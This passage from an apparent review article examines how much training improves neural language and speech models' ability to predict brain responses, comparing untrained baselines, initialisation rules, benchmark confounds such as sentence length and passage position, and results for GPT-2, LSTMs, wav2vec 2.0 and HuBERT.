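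*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* proposes this explanation for how well untrained models predicted the brain responses of people listening to *The Little Prince*. A fixed random vector for each word, with no further processing, predicted the responses as well as an untrained LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time) and better than untrained transformers. This fits the explanation because a transformer mixes the surrounding words into each word's vector, so two occurrences of "sheep" no longer match exactly. If their similarity in the example fell to 0.6, the prediction for "sheep" would drop from 0.4 to 0.24.

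The effects of repeated words can also be mistaken for grammatical knowledge. For his master's thesis, *The Hidden Knowledge of Untrained Neural Language Models*, Ware (2024) ran about 8,000 words of text through nine untrained copies of GPT-2. He could predict a word's frequency and part of speech from the activations above chance. About 20% of units in the layer of initial word vectors seemed to respond selectively to determiners such as "the" and "this", and almost none to nouns or adjectives. But "the" made up 54% of the determiners, so many of these units may have been responding only to that word.

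### Context, length and position

Repeated words explain less of the result on the Pereira 2018 sentences. The dataset has one brain response per sentence, and many researchers match it with the activations for the last word only. A fixed vector for that word carries no information about the rest of the sentence. Ware found that GPT-2's initial word vectors predicted these responses at close to chance, while the first transformer layer, which mixes in earlier words, predicted them well above chance.

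In an untrained transformer, this mixing is close to plain averaging. Self-attention gives each earlier token a weight that depends on a score, and with small random parameters all the scores are near zero. By a rough calculation, scores in the 12-layer GPT-2 with its usual starting parameters have a standard deviation of about 0.3. A token whose score is one standard deviation above zero gets only about a third more weight than a token whose score is zero. The result is roughly an average of the passage so far, and sentences from the same passage have similar activations because they share much of their context.

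GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position in the input. These vectors are random before training, but position 40 gets the same one every time, so activations at similar points in different passages have something in common.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) also explains how an untrained GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, encodes sentence length. Each layer applies the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, they average 0, but the outputs average 1/√(4π), or about 0.28. Every token therefore gets a similar offset, and these offsets add up when researchers sum the activations over a sentence. With one token per word, the total for a single unit would be about 2 for a seven-word sentence and about 5 for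 an 18-word sentence.

Feghhi and colleagues then tested whether the untrained network predicted anything beyond what the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's place in the passage could predict. They held out whole passages, used ten random seeds and measured the share of variance explained. A regression on those two features alone did better, on average across voxels, than any regression that included the network's activations. Adding the activations significantly improved the predictions in fewer than 2% of voxels, and in none after correction for the number of tests.

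### Two ways to draw GPT-2's weights

How much context, length and position an untrained network encodes depends on its starting weights as well as its architecture. Hosseini and colleagues tested two untrained copies of GPT-2 with different starting weights on the Pereira 2018 sentences. The copy with the default weights from the Hugging Face software library scored well above chance (p < 0.0001). When they instead drew all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, the score was around zero (p = 0.14).

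The difference is surprising because the Hugging Face default also uses a standard deviation of 0.02 for most weights. The clearest exception is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each unit by an adjustable number. Hugging Face starts these multipliers at 1. Hosseini and colleagues drew them from N(0, 0.02) as well, which makes the signals entering self-attention about 50 times weaker. Each token's vector then probably stays close to its initial value, so the last word's activations carry little information about the sentence. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Hosseini and colleagues found that activity still passed from layer to layer, and that changing the standard deviation of the weights had little effect.

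Ware got a different result when he tried to recreate the Gaussian version. He redrew only the 12 sets of weights in GPT-2's first block, and his networks still predicted the Pereira 2018 responses. Their scores stayed almost constant from the first layer to the last. Networks described with a term such as "Gaussian initialisation" can therefore behave quite differently.

The choice of untrained network has a large effect on the training gain. *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the smallest GPT-2 on the Pereira 2018 sentences. The trained network scored 0.38 and untrained copies with Hugging Face's default weights averaged 0.16, so the gain is 0.22, or 58% of the trained score. With a baseline that scores zero, the gain would be 0.38, which is 73% larger.

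### Which parts of the network matter

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested which parts of an untrained transformer produce its score. They started with random token vectors and added the components of a single Llama block one at a time, using five seeds for each version. To compare the versions fairly, they kept the 4,096 units in each that best distinguished sentences from lists of made-up words. Neuroscientists use the same contrast to find a person's language areas.

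The last token's vector alone scored close to zero, and processing it further without any other tokens did not help. Adding attention raised the score sharply, but so did simply averaging the token vectors. Adding position information and the block's other main component, a feedforward network, did not improve it further. Combining information across words therefore mattered most. Using more attention heads, each of which mixes the tokens with its own random weights, also raised the score.

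The networks also scored higher with a byte-pair tokeniser, which keeps common words whole and splits rare words into pieces, than with one that gives every word a single token. The number of pieces in a word therefore carries some information about how common the word is. The pieces come from letter sequences that occur often in real text, so even an "untrained" language model usually contains one component fitted to language.

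AlKhamissi and colleagues used these results to build SUMA, a shallow untrained network that applies layer normalisation and multi-head attention twice with the same random weights. They designed it using three datasets and tested it on two more. The table lists its raw scores beside those of the smallest GPT-2.

| Dataset | GPT-2, trained | GPT-2, untrained | SUMA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018, fMRI, read | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
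| Short stories, fMRI, listened | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Eight-word sentences, electrodes, read | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Six-word sentences, fMRI, read (not used in design) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| *Harry Potter* chapter, fMRI, read (not used in design) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

SUMA beat the trained GPT-2 on four of the five datasets, but some of these scores look suspicious. On the short stories, it reached 0.44 against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.16. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the ceilings are too low, which fits Maier and colleagues' finding about ceilings estimated from other people's responses. Alternatively, activations averaged over a long context may change slowly, like the blood signal, and so follow drifts in the recording that have little to do with language.

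The six-word sentences are a harder test. Each participant read 1,000 unrelated sentences in a different random order, and the researchers averaged the responses across participants, which removes most of the effect of slow drifts. The trained GPT-2 clearly outperformed SUMA on this test.

### Built-in bias or weak benchmarks

Some researchers see the untrained scores as evidence that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Developers have chosen architectures and starting weights that learn language efficiently, much as evolution shaped the brain before any individual starts to learn. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that biases in the starting weights may be "akin to innate, evolution-shaped, aspects of brain structure".

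The best support for this reading comes from results other than the brain scores. Like human language areas, SUMA's selected units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and grammatical nonsense, and least to lists of made-up words. SUMA's output also made language easier to learn. When AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a single transformer block to predict text, its perplexity (lower means better predictions) was 22 with activations from SUMA's selected units as input and 60 with random token vectors.

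AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues later compared six untrained architectures, with five seeds each, in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). Those that combined information across words matched the brain better than those that processed only the last token. Untrained models also scored above chance on tests of grammar, but not on tests of world knowledge and reasoning.

Much of this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose SUMA's units because they responded more to sentences than to made-up words, so part of the response pattern follows from the selection. The pattern also disappeared when they replaced the byte-pair tokeniser with a word-based one, which suggests the pattern depends on text statistics built into the tokeniser. The two initialisations of GPT-2 had the same architecture but very different scores. Hosseini and colleagues warn against treating untrained scores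 as evidence that architecture alone can capture human responses to language.

The opposite reading is that untrained networks score well because the benchmarks are weak. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no words, only smooth markers of time within each passage. They tested it on the Pereira 2018 sentences using shuffled splits, as several earlier studies had, which put sentences from the same passage into both the training and test data. The model outperformed the trained GPT-2 XL and accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. Hadidi and colleagues' finding that position and word rate fully explain untrained scores also supports this reading.

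AlKhamissi and colleagues found another weakness in the electrode data. Untrained models scored about as well on it when given random tokens instead of the sentences participants had read. Most words in that dataset occur only once, and an untrained model has not learned anything that makes one new word more meaningful than another.

The two groups disagree about how much of the untrained score comes from sentence length and position. AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test with SUMA and found that length and position explained only a small part of its score. This does not contradict the result for GPT-2 XL, because SUMA is a different network. The 2025 study used a stricter test that held out whole topics. The trained models' raw scores halved and the untrained models' scores fell even more, but the untrained models still reached about 50% of the trained score. Length and position could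 still explain that remaining score, because sentences in passages on a new topic also vary in length and position.

Untrained GPT-2 scored 0.21 on the six-word sentences, even though they are all the same length and none belongs to a passage. This is better evidence that untrained networks encode something beyond sentence length and passage. Repeated words or word frequency could still explain the score, and neither explanation requires an architecture that resembles the brain.

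For the Pereira 2018 sentences, the evidence favours the explanation that untrained models score well because the benchmark is weak. This conclusion does not extend to every study of language models and the brain. *Open reviews* (2025), on the website of the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, describes the problem with shuffled splits as affecting "a particular thread of papers". The conclusion also does not make the untrained scores of speech models meaningless, because loudness and spectral change are among the features the auditory cortex processes.

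Weak benchmarks also affect the training gain. Subtracting the untrained score removes the influence of position or length only if the trained and untrained networks encode it equally well. If training makes the network encode position better, part of ΔR will reflect position.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

A study should use several random seeds, average their scores and report how much they vary. Feghhi and colleagues used ten seeds, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used five. Ware's nine untrained copies of GPT-2 gave very similar results, so a few seeds are probably enough for this network. But adding seeds does not remove the effect of the rule that generates the weights. Copies drawn by the Hugging Face rule could all give similar results, as could copies drawn from N(0, 0.02), and the two groups would still give very different training gains.

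Researchers therefore need to report the rule in enough detail for others to reproduce it. They should give the distribution used for each type of weight, including the multipliers in layer normalisation, and the software version if they rely on its defaults. For text models, they should also name the tokeniser.

Comparing a trained network with several baselines helps show where a gain comes from. If the network outperforms a randomly initialized one but not a copy of itself with shuffled weights, the distribution of its weights may be enough to explain the gain. Comparison with a network trained on other material can show whether the training had to involve speech or language. Researchers can also fit the encoding model with only simple variables, such as loudness and spectrum for speech, or word rate, position and sentence length for text. Adding each network's activations then shows how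 much they improve prediction beyond those variables, and whether the trained network still has an advantage.

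## Measuring the gain in speech models

Millet and colleagues left one copy of wav2vec 2.0 untrained and trained others on sounds without speech, on foreign speech and on the listener's own language. Comparing these copies shows how much of the training gain comes from exposure to sound in general, how much from speech and how much from the listener's own language.

### Five versions of one network

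The researchers assembled four collections of recordings and cut each to about 600 hours. One contained English speech and another French, both from the Common Voice project, and a third contained Mandarin speakers reading aloud. The fourth came from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, with speech and all other sounds people make, including laughter and singing, removed. They trained one copy of wav2vec 2.0 on each collection, using the same settings and 400,000 weight updates, and kept the version of each copy that did best on recordings they had set aside.

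A speech-trained network counted as native or foreign depending on the listener. The French network was native for the 28 French speakers and foreign for everyone else. The researchers also trained a fifth kind of network with the same architecture on the same speech recordings, but used labels to teach it to identify the phonemes in each recording.

The native network predicted brain responses significantly better than the untrained one in all three language groups, but the gain was small compared with the untrained network's score. In the Narratives listeners, the average score across the cortex was 0.019 for the untrained network and 0.025 for the native one, so the untrained network reached about three quarters of the trained score. Evanson and colleagues also found a training gain for wav2vec 2.0 in electrode recordings, so the effect does not depend on fMRI.

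### Three steps from random weights to native speech

The table shows how much each kind of training added, first as a difference in brain score across all 412 listeners and then as a percentage of the noise ceiling in the Narratives listeners.

| Step | ΔR, all listeners | Share of gain | Points of the ceiling, Narratives | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech sounds over untrained | 0.006 | 60% | 2.5 | 51% |
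| Foreign speech over non-speech sounds | 0.002 | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Native speech over foreign speech | 0.002 | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Total | 0.010 | 100% | 4.9 | 100% |

Across all listeners, about 60% of the gain over random weights appeared in a network trained without any speech. Among the Narratives listeners, the share was about half. In both cases, only a fifth to a quarter of the gain depended on the listener's own language.

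The first step seems to come from learning about sound in general, but Millet and colleagues did not test a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so some of it may come from cruder effects of training.

Part of the 0.002 gain in the second step may come from training on recordings that resemble the test material. Much of the speech in the speech collections is one person reading aloud, as in an audiobook, while AudioSet includes street noise, machines and animals. However, an earlier study cited by Millet and colleagues gives some independent support for a benefit from speech. In that study, Millet and King (2021), a network predicted 102 people's responses to speech better after training on speech recognition than after training on classifying everyday sounds.

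### Learning to analyse sound

Recordings from monkeys also suggest that much of what a speech model learns is useful for sound in general. In *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2024) played 499 English sentences and 303 monkey calls to three squirrel monkeys. They counted spikes from auditory cortex neurons in 50-millisecond bins and used regression to predict the counts from six speech recognition networks. They then reset each network to its starting weights and fitted the regression again.

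The trained networks made better predictions at almost every layer, and the best-predicting layer was always in a trained network. The results for monkey calls were similar, even though the networks were trained only on human speech. Squirrel monkeys do not understand English, so the gain cannot come from word knowledge shared by the networks and the listeners. More likely, training on speech recognition teaches a network to detect sound patterns that auditory neurons also respond to.

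The gain was large for the two networks that take the raw waveform as input, one of which is a version of wav2vec 2.0. It was much smaller for the four that take a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each moment. Ahmed and colleagues think this is because the waveform networks have to learn something like a spectrogram during training, while the others are given one.

In their explanation, small random weights keep each unit's input close to zero, where many activation functions are nearly linear. An untrained waveform network therefore does little more than filter the waveform, and the filtered waveform still swings above and below zero many times a second. To represent how loud each frequency is, a network has to convert those swings into a measure of their size, a nonlinear operation that random layers do poorly.

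If the same holds for human listeners, part of wav2vec 2.0's training gain comes from learning a frequency analysis that the inner ear already performs before sound reaches the cortex. An untrained network that takes a spectrogram as input would then be a stricter baseline. The effect may be weaker in fMRI, though, since untrained wav2vec 2.0 did well in Millet and colleagues' data.

### A survey of audio networks

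A gain in wav2vec 2.0 might not extend to other architectures and tasks. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues tested 19 networks. They trained ten themselves and took nine from other groups, which had built them for tasks that included transcribing speech, removing noise, separating speakers and captioning sounds.

The brain data came from two fMRI experiments, with 8 and 20 listeners. Everyone heard the same 165 two-second natural sounds, including speech, music, animals and machines. fMRI is too slow to track changes within such short clips, so the analysis used one response per voxel for each sound. The experiments therefore show how well a network distinguishes kinds of sound, but provide little evidence about how it follows a story.

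The researchers used a hand-built model of the auditory cortex as a baseline, made of filters that respond to particular rates of change over time and across frequencies. All ten of their own networks predicted the brain responses better than this filter model, but only about half of the nine other networks did, and some of the rest did much worse than it. A network can therefore perform a difficult audio task well and still predict responses in the auditory cortex poorly. The comparison cannot explain why some of the nine failed, because they differed in architecture, task and training data all at once.

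The researchers then shuffled the weights of every network. Each shuffled network predicted the responses less well than its trained original, and none outperformed the filter model. The difference between trained and shuffled networks was largest for three response patterns selective for pitch, speech and music. Shuffled networks still gave fairly good predictions of two other patterns, which follow a sound's frequency content.

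Tuckute and colleagues chose shuffling partly because they did not know how some of the networks had been initialized, and they regarded it as the more conservative test. Ahmed and colleagues argue that shuffled networks are a weaker baseline than networks with fresh random weights. Training makes weights larger, and once shuffled, these large weights push units out of their nearly linear range, which destroys information that small random weights would preserve. In the monkey data, untrained spectrogram networks did better than a regression on the spectrogram itself, whereas in the human data no shuffled network beat the filter model. The two studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question, but a gain over shuffled weights may well be larger than ΔR.

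### What the networks learn to do

Tuckute and colleagues also trained ten networks themselves, which allow a cleaner test of the training task's effect. They trained each of two architectures separately to recognise words, speakers, background sounds or musical genres, and trained a further version of each on the first three tasks together. Those three tasks used the same clips of someone speaking over background noise, and only the labels differed.

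Changing only the training labels changed which brain responses a network predicted well. Networks trained on words or speakers generally predicted the speech-selective pattern best. Networks trained on background sounds, which included many kinds of music, best predicted the patterns selective for pitch and music. One of the networks trained on three tasks gave the best predictions overall.

Training the word and speaker networks on speech without background noise made their predictions of cortical responses worse in both architectures and both groups of listeners. People usually hear speech against other sounds, so a network trained on clean recordings may never have to separate speech from those sounds as the auditory system does.

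Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, extended the survey to 36 networks, using the same two sets of brain data. Newer self-supervised networks trained on a mixture of speech, music and everyday sounds outperformed the more specialised networks from the earlier survey. Across all the networks, the match to the brain correlated strongly with average performance on six audio tasks (r above 0.8). Success on a range of tasks may therefore be a better guide to whether a network resembles the auditory cortex than success on a single task, such as removing noise.

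EnCodecMAE, a network that learns to fill in hidden stretches of audio, matched the brain considerably less well when trained only on clean speech than when trained only on music. Networks trained on mixed audio predicted even the speech-selective pattern better than networks trained only on speech did.

This appears to contradict Millet and colleagues' finding that speech training raises the score, but the difference is probably due to what people heard. The audiobook listeners heard only speech, so predicting their responses required a network to distinguish one speech sound from another. Predicting responses to the 165 clips required it to distinguish speech from dogs, pianos and running water, which are absent from the training data of a network trained only on speech. The benefit of speech training therefore seems to apply to following speech and may not extend to hearing in general.

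### Trained networks against hand-built features

Some widely cited evidence on speech models does not measure the training gain. Vaidya and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 and three other self-supervised speech models, all trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, against the cortical responses of six people listening to stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. One of the others, HuBERT, has the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 but a different training task. An algorithm first sorts short pieces of audio into groups, and the network then learns to predict each hidden piece's group.

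The researchers compared the networks with hand-designed features, including the spectrogram, the spectrotemporal filters described above, 14 features describing how a speaker articulates each phoneme, and a list of 985 numbers representing each word's meaning. They did not test untrained networks.

The best layer of every self-supervised network predicted brain responses better than the acoustic and articulatory features did. HuBERT's ninth layer scored highest. It also outperformed the word-meaning features within the auditory cortex and came close to them across the whole cortex. When the researchers combined this layer with the acoustic or articulatory features in one regression, those features explained almost nothing that the layer did not already explain.

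The networks clearly contain more information about the brain's responses than these features do. But we cannot tell how much of that information comes from training without also testing an untrained network. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of monkeys, some untrained networks also outperformed a hand-built baseline.

A score close to that of the word-meaning features also does not show that HuBERT represents meaning. When Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) removed simple features of sound and text from the activations of speech models, the models could no longer predict responses in the later language regions (*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*).

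Electrode recordings allow a similar comparison at a much finer time scale. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the auditory cortex in nine English-speaking patients, who heard up to 499 English sentences from 402 speakers. The researchers measured electrical activity at 70 to 150 cycles a second, which reflects the firing of neurons near the electrode.

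Their baseline was a regression on 208 acoustic and phonetic features, including the spectrogram, pitch and loudness. At each electrode, they divided the variance that a network explained by the variance that this baseline explained. In the STG, HuBERT's tenth layer reached 1.23 on average, or about 23% more variance than the baseline explained. In Heschl's gyrus, the best layer reached 1.03, which was not a significant improvement.

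Li and colleagues also looked at earlier stages of hearing. HuBERT reached 1.40 for the auditory nerve and 1.76 for the inferior colliculus, a centre in the midbrain. The neural responses were simulated by computer, so these results show that HuBERT resembles another model of the auditory system and are not direct evidence about the human midbrain.

The ratio's baseline is a set of features, not an untrained network, so the ratio does not measure the gain from training. The study also included a HuBERT with random weights. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the untrained waveform network in this study predicted cortical responses less well than a regression on the spectrogram, as in their own recordings. The gain therefore has the same direction in the human electrode data and the monkey data.

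Li and colleagues also used the random HuBERT to examine what training changes inside the network. They measured how closely each layer's self-attention weights followed the structure of speech, for example by concentrating on the previous phoneme or syllable. In the trained network, deeper layers attended more to the preceding phonemes and syllables. The random network, which had the same 12 layers, showed no such progression. In the STG, but not in Heschl's gyrus, layers whose attention followed the structure of speech more closely also predicted brain responses better. This correlation does not establish that attention to phonemes and syllables causes the better predictions, because it rests on only 12 layers and no experiment changed the attention directly.

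### The listener's own language

The smallest gains in Millet and colleagues' data are the most interesting for language learning, because a gain from native over foreign speech suggests that the network and the listener have learned some of the same things. But 85% of the listeners were English speakers, for whom the native network was always the one trained on the English recordings. If those recordings were better training material than the French and Mandarin ones, the average would show a native advantage even if matching the listener's language made no difference. A similar gain in each of the three language groups would rule this out, but the overall average does not show whether there was one.

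The researchers found a similar language effect in a behavioural test. They played three short sounds at a time to 386 other people, half French speakers and half English speakers, who judged whether the third sound was more like the first or the second. To give wav2vec 2.0 the same task, the researchers measured which of the first two sounds produced activations closer to those of the third.

People were better at telling apart the sounds of their own language, and the French and English networks were better with the language they were trained on. The untrained network and the one trained on non-speech sounds did worst. The networks were more accurate than the people, perhaps because online participants do not always pay attention. So 600 hours of speech are enough to tune the network to one language, as experience tunes a listener. The test does not show that this tuning raises the brain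 score.

Li and colleagues trained one HuBERT model on English and another on Mandarin. They recorded cortical responses from English and Mandarin speakers, none of whom understood the other language, as they listened to both. The table gives the difference between the two languages in the ratio to the feature baseline, at an early and a late layer.

| Network and listeners | Comparison | Last convolutional layer | Late transformer layer |
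|---|---|---|---|
| English | English speech minus Mandarin speech | 0.160 | 0.314 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin speech minus English speech | 0.293 | 0.405 |

Both networks predicted their listeners' responses better when the speech was in the language they shared, and the advantage was larger in the later layer. A regression on the spectrogram alone showed no significant difference between the languages in either group. The better-predicted language differed between the groups, so neither set of recordings was simply easier to predict.

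This result supports the fMRI finding but does not replicate it. Millet and colleagues kept the listener and the story the same and changed the network's training language. In the comparison above, the network's training and the listener's experience always match, and only the language of the recording changes. A HuBERT trained on English may represent Mandarin poorly, which would make its predictions less accurate for speakers of any language. Separating the two explanations requires testing each network on both groups of listeners with the same recordings.

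The sample was also small. Only three Mandarin speakers took part, and the tests treated electrodes, not people, as the unit of analysis.

### Training with and without labels

Infants learn to understand speech without phoneme labels, so speech models would be less convincing as models of how people learn if only supervised training made them match the brain. Millet and colleagues again provide the closest comparison, because they used the same architecture and the same 600 hours of speech for supervised and self-supervised training. The self-supervised network scored 0.002 higher than the one trained on phoneme labels.

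In the Narratives listeners, the untrained network reached 13.9% of the noise ceiling, the network trained with labels 18.3%, and the self-supervised network 18.8%. Training with labels therefore produced about 90% of the gain that self-supervised training produced. The difference between the two trained networks is as large as the one between native and foreign speech.

Vaidya and colleagues also found that the best layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted cortical responses better than Deep Speech 2, a network trained on transcripts of the same 960 hours of speech. Deep Speech 2 has a different architecture, so its lower score may not be due to the labels. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by also training HuBERT's architecture from scratch on transcripts. The self-supervised HuBERT had the highest average score everywhere except Heschl's gyrus.

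Further training on labelled data after self-supervised training does not seem to improve the match with cortical responses. In Li and colleagues' data, training wav2vec 2.0 further on transcripts did not improve the overall match in the STG, and it lowered the scores of the deep layers. These layers are closest to the output, so they probably adapt most to producing letters and lose other information, such as the speaker's identity or tone of voice. Pepino and colleagues found no significant difference between two networks trained on mixed audio and copies that had received further training on labelled sounds.

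Self-supervised networks match cortical responses at least as well as supervised ones, and this is among the better replicated results on speech models. It holds for fMRI and electrode recordings, and for stories and single sentences. It is less certain that self-supervised networks do better, because the one fMRI comparison that held both architecture and data constant found a difference of only 0.002.

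### How much audio a network needs

The 600 hours of speech that Millet and colleagues used are few by the standards of commercial speech models. They also tested five released networks of the wav2vec 2.0 family, trained on between 10,000 and 436,000 hours. Several of these were trained on different languages as well as more speech, and the two trained on the most audio are also larger, with 300 million and 1 billion weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of more audio. The experiment does establish that 600 hours are enough to produce a gain.

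Training on more audio does not guarantee a better match. Pepino and colleagues found that the Dasheng family of networks matched the brain less well than the EnCodecMAE and BEATs families, despite training on far more audio. Dasheng was trained on 272,000 hours of sound, compared with about 11,000 for EnCodecMAE and 5,000 for BEATs. Nearly all of Dasheng's training audio came from videos selected because the sound closely fitted the picture, such as a person speaking to the camera. The researchers suggest that this audio included too few of the background sounds that people hear all the time. But Dasheng also has a different training task, so the type of audio is only one possible explanation.

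## Measuring the gain in text language models

Even an untrained text model receives the transcript, so the baseline already includes the identity and timing of every word. The training gain therefore measures what the network learns about how words are used.

### From audiobook to activations

Forced-alignment software finds when each word is spoken by matching the transcript to the recording. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, this gives a list of each story's words and their onsets in seconds. The ten-minute test story has 1,839 words, or about three a second.

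The network then processes the transcript without the timings. For each word, researchers save the network's activations for that word and the text before it. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) gave their text models at least 256 tokens of context per word.

To turn these activations into a signal over time, researchers can treat each word as a brief pulse at its onset. If word i starts at time tᵢ and a unit's activation for it is aᵢ, the unit's time course is

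x(t) = Σ aᵢ h(t − tᵢ)

where h is the haemodynamic response function. They then sample x(t) once per fMRI image. The researchers behind *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* placed the pulses at the end of each word instead. For fMRI, a shift of a few tenths of a second hardly matters.

The time lag between word and response matters more with electrodes, because at a word's onset the network has received the whole word but the listener has heard only its first sound. Cheng and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 128 time lags, from two seconds before word onset to two seconds after, and kept the lag that gave the best prediction. Choosing the best of 128 scores inflates the result somewhat, as choosing the best layer does.

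The pulses also add the narrator's speaking rate to the regression. If a unit's activations average μ, then x(t) contains the term μ Σ h(t − tᵢ), a smoothed copy of the word rate. When the narrator speeds up from two words a second to three, this term rises by half, whatever the words are. Both trained and untrained networks have this term, and Hadidi and colleagues found that word rate is one of the variables that explain untrained networks' scores.

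Apart from these timings, the model gets no information about the sound, such as loudness, pitch, intonation or voice. The transcript also removes ambiguities that a listener has to resolve from context. For example, "flower" and "flour" sound the same but are different tokens. A text model can still predict responses in the auditory cortex, because a word sounds roughly the same each time the narrator says it, so the regression can learn the response to that sound from the word alone.

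### Forty-three models and three datasets

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) published the best-known comparison of trained and untrained text models, *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 models, from lists of fixed word vectors to GPT-2 XL, on three datasets, two from people reading and one from people listening. For each model, they reported the score of its best layer, divided by an estimated noise ceiling.

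| Dataset | Task and recording | People | Noise ceiling | Trained GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018 | Reading, fMRI | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Eight-word sentences | Reading, electrodes | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Short stories | Listening, fMRI | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

The widely noted scores near 100% apply only to reading. In the listening data, the score of 32% is relative to a ceiling of 0.20, so the correlation is about 0.06. The ceilings are also doubtful. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated them by predicting one person's responses from other people's and extrapolating to an infinite number of people, and Maier and colleagues found that this method gives ceilings that are too low. The test sentences also came from the same passages as the training sentences, and Feghhi and colleagues later showed that this lets a model score well by tracking time within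 a passage.

Training improved the scores by 53% on average across models and datasets, though untrained GPT-2 XL still averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Models that scored higher before training also tended to score higher after it (r = 0.74), which Schrimpf and colleagues took as a sign that architecture matters.

The average gain of 53% varied widely between datasets. Training helped most on the Pereira 2018 sentences. On the other two datasets, it did not always change the score, and it lowered the scores of some models. The average gain therefore mainly reflects reading, and the study gives little support for a gain in people who listened.

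In AlKhamissi and colleagues' results, training added 0.05 to the smallest GPT-2's score on the short stories but nothing on the electrode recordings, probably because the recordings are a weak test. Some models therefore match listeners' brain responses better after training, but five people are too few to establish how much better.

### Four types of model trained on the same text

Schrimpf and colleagues used models as released, which differed in size, vocabulary and training text. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* describes a more controlled experiment with far more listeners. The fMRI data came from an early release of the *Little Prince* recordings, in which 51 people heard the whole book.

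The researchers trained four types of model themselves: GloVe, an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT. GloVe gives each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. BERT is a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. All four shared a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Every model except GloVe had one, two or four layers of 768 units, which made GPT-2 and BERT much smaller than their released versions.

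The researchers avoided two problems that affect many other studies. They used the activations of all layers at once in the regression, so they did not have to choose a best layer. They also averaged scores over the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently across listeners, a selection that did not depend on any model.

Before training, the LSTM and a set of fixed random word vectors both scored about 0.063. The four-layer BERT scored about 0.007 lower than the LSTM, and the four-layer GPT-2 scored about 0.016 lower. The researchers attribute this difference to repeated words.

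Training raised the score of every type of model:

| Model | Training gain (ΔR) |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.015 |
| LSTM | 0.031 |
| BERT | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 0.045 |

This is much better evidence of a gain in listeners than the short stories provide. All four gains were highly significant, though the reported tests use voxels as the sample, and voxels are not independent. The models that use context gained two to three times as much as GloVe, which cannot represent how a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

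GPT-2 gained more than the LSTM largely because it started lower. After training, the four-layer versions scored almost the same, at 0.099 for GPT-2 and 0.100 for the LSTM, with BERT at 0.106. Comparisons between architectures need the trained scores as well as ΔR, because a model that gains more does not necessarily end up matching cortical responses better. BERT can use words the listener has not heard yet, which may account for some of its lead.

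Extra layers improved the scores of trained networks only. Going from one layer to four raised the trained GPT-2's score from 0.080 to 0.099 but lowered the untrained network's by 0.006, so the training gain was about 0.025 larger in the deeper network. For the LSTM, the extra layers raised the trained score by 0.004 and barely changed the untrained one.

The advantage of context over fixed word vectors may depend on the models and the analysis. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* also uses *The Little Prince*, with speakers of English, Mandarin and French. In that study, several versions of BERT did not consistently outperform fixed word vectors, although they predicted some of the signal that the fixed vectors missed. The analysis averaged the voxels within each of 416 brain regions, which could hide differences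 between neighbouring voxels. It also used released models trained on different texts. The controlled experiment is better evidence of what context adds, but it used only one story in one language.

### More text, or more suitable text

The researchers also trained the LSTM on six collections of text. One was a 425-megabyte sample of Wikipedia. Four were nested samples of Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and the last combined the largest Gutenberg sample with Wikipedia.

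| Training text | Size | Perplexity, 1 layer | Brain score, 1 layer | Perplexity, 2 layers | Brain score, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 425 MB | 167 | 0.083 | 160 | 0.085 |
| Gutenberg, small | 240 MB | 46 | 0.097 | 43 | 0.097 |
| Gutenberg, medium | 737 MB | 39 | 0.096 | 36 | 0.097 |
| Gutenberg, large | 2.2 GB | 36 | 0.093 | 33 | 0.103 |
| Gutenberg, extra large | 4.4 GB | 34 | 0.092 | 31 | 0.098 |
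| Gutenberg and Wikipedia | 4.8 GB | 35 | 0.096 | 32 | 0.098 |

The scores suggest that the source of the training text matters more than its size, although the paper concludes that size strongly affects the brain score and warns against models trained on small collections such as Wikipedia. The smallest Gutenberg sample is little more than half the size of the Wikipedia sample, yet it produced clearly better scores. Within Gutenberg, training on 18 times as much text slightly lowered the one-layer LSTM's score and left the two-layer LSTM's score almost unchanged.

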